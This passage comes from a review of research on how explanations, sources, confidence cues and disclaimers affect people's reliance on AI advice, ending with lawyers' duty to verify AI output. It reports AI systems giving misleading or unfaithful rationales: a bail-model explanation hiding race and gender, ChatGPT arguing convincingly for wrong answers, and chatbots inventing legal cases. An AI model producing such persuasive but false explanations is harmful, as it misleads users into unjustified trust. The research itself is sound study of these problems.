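Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that overreliance is an unavoidable bias. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and often reasonably decide not to check. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. They think explanations failed to do this in many earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, to check a program's estimate of the calories in a photographed meal, a user might have to guess the calories in each listed ingredient and add them up.

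Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance on AI, meaning acceptance of its wrong answers, in five studies with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In some conditions the AI also explained its answer, for instance by highlighting a path. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. As the mazes became harder, people given an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those without one. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the mazes were hard.

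The rule for Marta's order forms, that checking is worthwhile when p × L > c, gives the same pattern. Suppose the AI is wrong about one maze in five, and a wrong answer costs a participant five minutes' pay. Accepting every answer then costs her an average of one minute's pay per maze. If a hard maze takes three minutes to solve, solving it herself to check the AI isn't worthwhile. Tracing a highlighted path takes perhaps 20 seconds, so she will check if she has the explanation. If she can solve an easy maze in 15 seconds, she will check with or without the path.

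This account explains why explanations so often make no difference, but it is less good at explaining why they do harm. If an explanation is too much work to check, we would expect people to ignore it and accept wrong advice about as often as before, yet Bansal's participants accepted wrong advice more often. The highlights or arguments must have persuaded them of something, which fits better with the idea that people read explanations as a sign that the aid is competent.

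### Whether the user can verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare such cases to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. When a program predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, a list of the factors behind the prediction describes how the program reached it, but nobody can use the list to check whether the prediction is correct.

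To support the rule, they sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

| Explanation | Results | Person and AI together beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the user verify the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Does not | 24 | 3, but showing only the answer and its confidence also achieved this |

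The pattern is striking, but it rests on few positive cases. Fok and Weld also decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, when they could already see the studies' results. They admit that verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on the person, the task and the explanation. Even in a maze it can be one-sided, because a valid path proves that there is a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A stronger test would be to have other people rate explanations for verifiability before running the experiments.

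It is also a demanding standard that a person and an AI together must beat either one alone. An explanation could help people decide when to follow the AI, and the pair could still do worse than the AI alone. In Zhang's experiment, confidence scores calibrated people's reliance on the AI without improving accuracy.

Verifiability and the effort of checking are nearly the same idea. If an explanation gives no way to verify an answer, reading it more carefully won't help, however little effort that takes. According to the competence account, people who can't check an answer, or don't think it worth the trouble, go by how convincing the system seems. Together, the accounts cover most of the results. They predict that explanations will help with hard problems whose answers are easy to check, do little where people can easily judge for themselves, and do harm where a wrong answer sounds as convincing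 as a right one.

None of this requires the user to understand the system. A participant who traces a path through a maze learns nothing about how the AI found it and needn't change her opinion of the AI. She relies on the AI appropriately because she checks every answer, so she needs neither Hoffman's mental model nor, in a sense, trust. Fok and Weld say that whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind.

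A mental model of a decision aid is more useful when people can't check everything, because it helps them choose what to check. Ruth, the weather forecaster, has no time to compare every radar estimate with the rain gauges. She checks on nights with melting snow, because she knows it makes the radar estimates less reliable. An experiment that presents one case at a time, with an explanation for each, gives people little chance to show this skill. Fok and Weld restrict their claim to decisions made this way, and accept that faithful explanations may help people find a program's faults or predict how it will handle new kinds of cases.

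### Explanations that mislead

A person who can't verify an explanation can also be deceived by it. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) showed that a misleading explanation can lead people to trust a bad model. Their example was a program for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. An explanation can predict such a program's decisions fairly accurately from correlated facts, such as where a defendant lives, while hiding the use of race and gender, which is the reason to reject the program. People with legal training were more willing to trust the program when they saw such an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes the danger as plausible but incorrect rationales.

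In this case, Hoffman's chain fails near the beginning, because the explanation may satisfy its readers but gives them a false mental model and unjustified trust. His goodness checklist might not reveal the problem either. It covers whether an explanation is understandable, detailed and complete, and an independent judge who had only the text could answer yes to all of these. To find the error, someone would have to compare the explanation with the program itself. Sanneman and Shah similarly note that a robot may do a task well and explain it badly, so they want users to know how reliable its explanations are as well as its work.

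Lena Kästner and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, argue that developers should instead engineer primarily for trustworthiness, since explanations don't reliably produce trust. They also want users' trust, but don't assume it will follow. Explanations can still help make a system trustworthy. The highlighted snow would have been valuable even if no user had ever seen it, because it showed the developers that they needed better photographs. Atf and Lewis likewise put lasting trustworthiness ahead of immediate trust.

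The proposal has the advantage of not rewarding anyone for the bail explanation, which raised trust in a bad program without improving it. But users must still recognise a trustworthy system. Paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers got no benefit from them, however good they were. Few systems are trustworthy for everything, so someone also has to notice when a good one has reached its limits. The Air Force paper distinguishes the cues that a system provides from users' *perceptions* of its trustworthiness. Improving the system changes only what the cues can accurately indicate, and users still have to notice them and interpret them correctly.

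Some cues do seem to help, such as the confidence scores in Zhang's experiment. *AI, Take the Wheel* also mentions "model facts" labels for clinicians, which show how well a model's stated confidence matches its results and which improved the calibration of trust. These labels don't try to explain how the model works. They are only as reliable as their figures, and a busy doctor can't check those any more than readers of the bail explanation could check what it left out, so someone with access to the model has to check them for her.

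## Language models that explain their own answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that have learnt to write from huge amounts of text. When someone asks a chatbot a factual question, it usually adds a paragraph of supporting detail to the answer, and users read this as the explanation. For the classifiers discussed so far, a separate method such as LIME produced the explanation by examining the model from outside. A language model writes both the answer and the explanation, so a reason to doubt the answer is also a reason to doubt the explanation.

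A language model's explanation of a wrong answer can still help readers reject that answer. One question in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. ChatGPT's argument for "yes" put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. Brazil's share is therefore about half, so a reader who compares the two figures can reject the answer without consulting another source.

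When an answer contains no slip like that, many readers judge it by how it sounds. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, cites experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were true. A person who is out of her depth often hesitates or becomes vague, and listeners adjust their trust, but a chatbot's wrong answer may read as smoothly as a right one. Training may add to the problem. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and that developers often tune models on people's preferences.

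### An argument for either answer

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the model actually arrived at its answer. Kim and colleagues treat a chatbot's explanations as arguments that its answer is correct, without assuming that they are faithful. These arguments may have little to do with why the model gave the answer.

To prepare their experiment, the researchers took 12 factual questions with two possible answers each and asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right. It argued for both. Its arguments for the wrong answers cannot have described how it chose those answers, because the researchers had chosen them. Yet these arguments were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when the researchers asked only the question, and 9 of the 12 contained no contradiction.

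Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, similarly obtained reasons for doubt. In one physics question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. When the researchers instructed it to mention that it was not sure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. The model gave this invalid reason because the instruction called for doubt.

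These artificial conditions don't show how often explanations are unfaithful when a model chooses its own answer. Researchers can test this more directly by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out part of the reason for the answer.

Fok and Weld argued that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a reader who can verify the answer, as with the two population figures. It matters more to someone who wants to predict what the model will do next. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers a question about Brazil and writes that it compared two census figures. A user may conclude that it will do as well on a similar question about Nigeria. She has no good grounds for that conclusion if the chatbot actually reproduced a sentence common in its training text.

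### Confidence that users cannot see

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text (tokens). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gives to A, B, C or D and treat this as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the words. Steyvers and colleagues wanted to know how much of the information in these probabilities reaches users through explanations.

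Each of 301 participants in the United States judged 40 answers. Some saw answers that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 gave to multiple-choice exam questions, and others saw answers that a small version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions. Participants read the explanation for each answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right and PaLM 2 only 50 percent. Participants used to better results from chatbots might reasonably have expected more.

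That excuse doesn't apply to the other measure, which doesn't depend on the general level of trust. It measures how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Answers | Model's confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

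This is close to what Lee and See call resolution. The models' probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, but people who read the explanations did only slightly better than chance.

In a second experiment, other participants saw explanations of three lengths, each expressing low, medium or high certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies, with a median of 9 words, contained only the answer and a statement of certainty. Participants trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Between a right answer and a wrong one, they were more confident in the right one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with the briefest replies.

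Stated certainty also had a strong effect. Participants trusted answers less after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure". But Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence, so participants who paid attention to them were often misled. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording reflected its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In that subset, participants' estimates came closer to the models' accuracy, and participants distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

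Matching the wording therefore seems to raise both justified trust and justified mistrust, though no participant used a chatbot that worked this way. The matched wording didn't help participants answer the exam questions. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. As in Zhang's experiment with census profiles, people gained nothing from knowing when to doubt the model because they had no better answer of their own. Outside an experiment, they could look the answer up.

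### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether sources and explanations help people decide which of a chatbot's answers to accept. Their 308 participants each answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

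| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

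Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they mostly raised reliance in general. When Theta was wrong, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65 percent of the time if it gave no explanation, but only 28 percent of the time if it gave one. Hoffman and colleagues had warned that explanations can suppress curiosity, and here they did so when a further question would have been most useful.

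Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they increased both justified trust and justified mistrust. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some wrote that just having links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had none. Their trust was more like that of Nadia, who trusted a good program because its screen looked professional. Kim's links led to real and relevant pages, but *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites research in which people also trusted answers with invented or irrelevant references. Their trust typically fell once someone had checked the references and found them inaccurate.

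Whether explanations or sources lead to more correct answers depends on how often the model is right. In Kim's experiment, where Theta was right half the time, participants got about 53 percent right with sources alone and 48 percent with explanations alone. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 percent of the time, they would get about 69 percent right with sources and 72 percent with explanations. Explanations would lead to more correct answers than sources once the model was right more than about three quarters of the time. A developer who tested a good model and looked only at users' overall scores might therefore choose explanations without noticing that explanations made users easier to mislead.

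Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. Participants agreed with these answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The contradictions led to justified mistrust, and they were a good reason for it. But three questions are very few, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether a careless contradiction would also make people doubt a correct answer. A model that contradicts itself less often will also give its users fewer such warnings when it is wrong.

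### Warnings, highlights and hidden answers

Developers can also try to make users more careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of doing this with 400 participants. They answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answers.

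One group saw the advice as the model wrote it, with an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw it with red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw an argument or calculation that stopped just before the answer, which they had to work out themselves.

On the logic questions, hiding the answer and highlighting both helped people resist wrong advice. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, but that decrease was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, because people followed right advice more and wrong advice less. On the jars, none of the three methods improved appropriate reliance.

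The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so it gave no clue to which was which. It may have prompted people to reread the question. Rereading would help with a logic puzzle, where a careful reader can find the flaw in an argument, but not with estimating the number of beans in a jar, where many are hidden. The result may also be due to chance, since the study had only two logic questions and made several comparisons. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer, as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

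Their main measure can also be misleading. It divides how often people follow good advice by how often they follow bad advice. If people follow 80 percent of good advice and 60 percent of bad advice, the ratio is 1.33. If a warning lowers both rates by 30 percentage points, the ratio rises to 1.67, even though people have only become less willing to follow advice of either kind. The disclaimer result doesn't have this problem, but a higher ratio for highlighting or hidden answers would be hard to interpret without the two separate rates.

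Highlighting low-probability words can also mislead, because a low probability may mean that the model could easily have written a synonym, not that the statement is doubtful. For example, a chatbot might assign a very high probability to 1848 as the year of a treaty but split the probability for the verb between "signed" and "concluded", so the highlight would fall on the verb.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw uncertainty marked token by token agreed with the model more often. Marking it more coarsely, on the relations stated in the answer, led participants to do less fact-checking of their own. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked parts were safe. Benk and Sokol cite a 2026 paper by Ojewale and colleagues on visual uncertainty cues, with a title that begins *More is not better*.

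The results so far compare as follows.

| Change to the reply | Tested by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Longer explanation | Steyvers and colleagues | Raised trust in general |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Steyvers and colleagues (simulation) | Raised justified trust and justified mistrust |
| Explanation added | Kim and colleagues | Raised reliance in general |
| Sources added | Kim and colleagues | Raised justified trust and justified mistrust |
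| Explanation that contradicts itself | Kim and colleagues | Raised justified mistrust |
| Disclaimer | Bo and colleagues | Raised both on logic questions, but not on jars |
| Highlighted words | Bo and colleagues | Mostly lowered reliance in general |
| Hidden answer | Bo and colleagues | Mostly lowered reliance in general, and took more time |
| Uncertainty marked token by token | *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Raised agreement with the model |

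Most of these labels describe how well trust fits the system, not the grounds for that trust. Mixed results are also common outside research on language models. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments on AI advice and classed the effect of interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six.

Steyvers, Kim and Bo all used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so users who accept every answer will be right more often. But they will also see fewer errors that could teach them when to be careful, and a better model's wrong answers may be harder to recognise when they are fluent.

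### One system, thousands of tasks

The program in the factory example diagnosed three kinds of fault, so an operator could learn its accuracy on each. A chatbot may translate a letter, plan a diet, correct a spreadsheet and summarise a contract for the same user. Nobody has a complete list of its functions, so it is very hard to achieve functional specificity, which means trusting each function according to what it can do.

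Users can't safely infer what a language model does well by analogy with people. Someone who writes a good essay on tax law can probably add up a column of figures, but a language model may do one well and the other badly. Bo and colleagues mention people who assume that language models are good at mathematics because they are computer programs. The style of the replies doesn't help much, because a chatbot can sound equally confident about everything. A user may therefore, like Anna in the factory, trust it equally on all tasks.

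Measuring accuracy task by task takes a lot of work. If a chatbot is right about 80 percent of the time on some task, an office needs about 64 checked answers to estimate that figure to within 10 percentage points, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 40 different tasks, it needs more than 2,500 checked answers. When the developer replaces the model, the office has to start again or assume the old results still hold.

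An update can make a user's well-founded trust out of date, as happened to Omar when his skin program became worse without his knowledge. Checking the version number gives users only limited protection. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, reports that a model's performance is often unstable even under the same version name.

Users who notice a decline may not change what they do. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice. Only one deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, and in that study people's reliance fell less than their ratings of trust. If this is common, a user's trust can have fairly good temporal specificity while she still acts on advice she has begun to doubt.

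A user could ask a chatbot how well it performs a task, but the reply would come from the system she is trying to judge, so she needs evidence from outside it.

### What lawyers have to check

Lawyers now have a formal duty to deal with this problem. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised them to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of any AI tool they use and to check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. Since June 2026, New York's courts have had a model rule that individual judges may adopt. It requires anyone who uses AI in a filing to review the filing carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases or statutes.

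Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, matches these duties to concepts from research on automation.

| Duty | Concept | What the lawyer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool | Calibration | How well this tool does this task |
| Verify in proportion to the tool and task | Functional specificity | Which tasks it does well and which badly |
| Review before filing | Reliance decision | Whether this particular output is right |

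He points out that the documents imposing these duties don't mention trust, because the law regulates what people do rather than their attitudes. A lawyer may trust a chatbot completely as long as she checks its work as carefully as if she distrusted it. But she has to decide how much to check, which requires a realistic view of where it fails.

Proportionate verification depends on which tasks a tool does badly and, as with Marta's order forms, on how serious an error would be and how long a check takes. Williams covers some of this when he asks for evidence of how often legal AI tools fail, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. He finds that existing studies measure only how often particular tools failed at a single time. In the studies he cites, general-purpose models gave wrong answers to between 58 and 82 percent of questions about case law, and commercial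 legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent. These figures don't show how well a current tool would draft a particular brief.

A lawyer's chance of catching an error in a chatbot's answer depends on the kind of error. Errors of *commission*, such as an invented case or a misquoted judgment, appear in the text, and she can check them against a legal database. But if the chatbot leaves out a decision that binds the court, which is an error of *omission*, rereading the answer won't reveal it, and she can find the decision only by doing the research herself.

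Suppose a brief would take Leila four hours to research and three to write. A chatbot drafts it in moments, with 20 citations. She needs 100 minutes to look up the citations and an hour to check the reasoning, so she still saves more than four hours. But if she also repeats the research to find out what the chatbot missed, she saves only 20 minutes. The time spent checking can cancel most of the benefit of using AI, a problem Williams calls the "verification-value paradox".

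Williams suggests that a lawyer can split a task and give the tool only the parts that it does well and that she can verify. Leila could do the research herself and let the chatbot draft the text from the cases she found. Once she had compared the draft's citations with her own list, she would have good grounds for trusting it not to contain invented cases. She would also have good grounds for not trusting the chatbot to search for cases at all.

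New York's courts make a similar but much broader distinction for their own staff. They consider general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research, but treat translation and transcription as less sensitive. Approval by the courts' technology division means that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for a particular task. A court employee who treats approval as evidence that the tool does good legal work has misunderstood what the division tested.

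Williams mainly objects that legal institutions require training, checklists and signatures instead of evidence about the tools. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to independently verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. Williams argues that the policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and the task required. That reading seems generous, because a lawyer shouldn't need an error rate to know that he should look up the cases he cites. The lack of evidence is a better excuse for errors of omission, since checking for them completely means redoing the work.

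He proposes shared tests that report failure rates for each legal task and software that lets law offices run such tests on their own documents. This fits poorly with his claim that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each is a particular piece of writing, since a failure rate for briefs is itself a statistic. Leila can't learn from that rate whether today's brief omits an important case, but it can help her decide whether to repeat the research.

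People who represent themselves in court need such evidence most. When they sign a filing, they take on some of the same duties as a lawyer, and many use AI because they have no other help. Williams reports that low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. A litigant who learns that her chatbot invents cases can try to look up each one it cites, but she is much less likely to find a case it left out.
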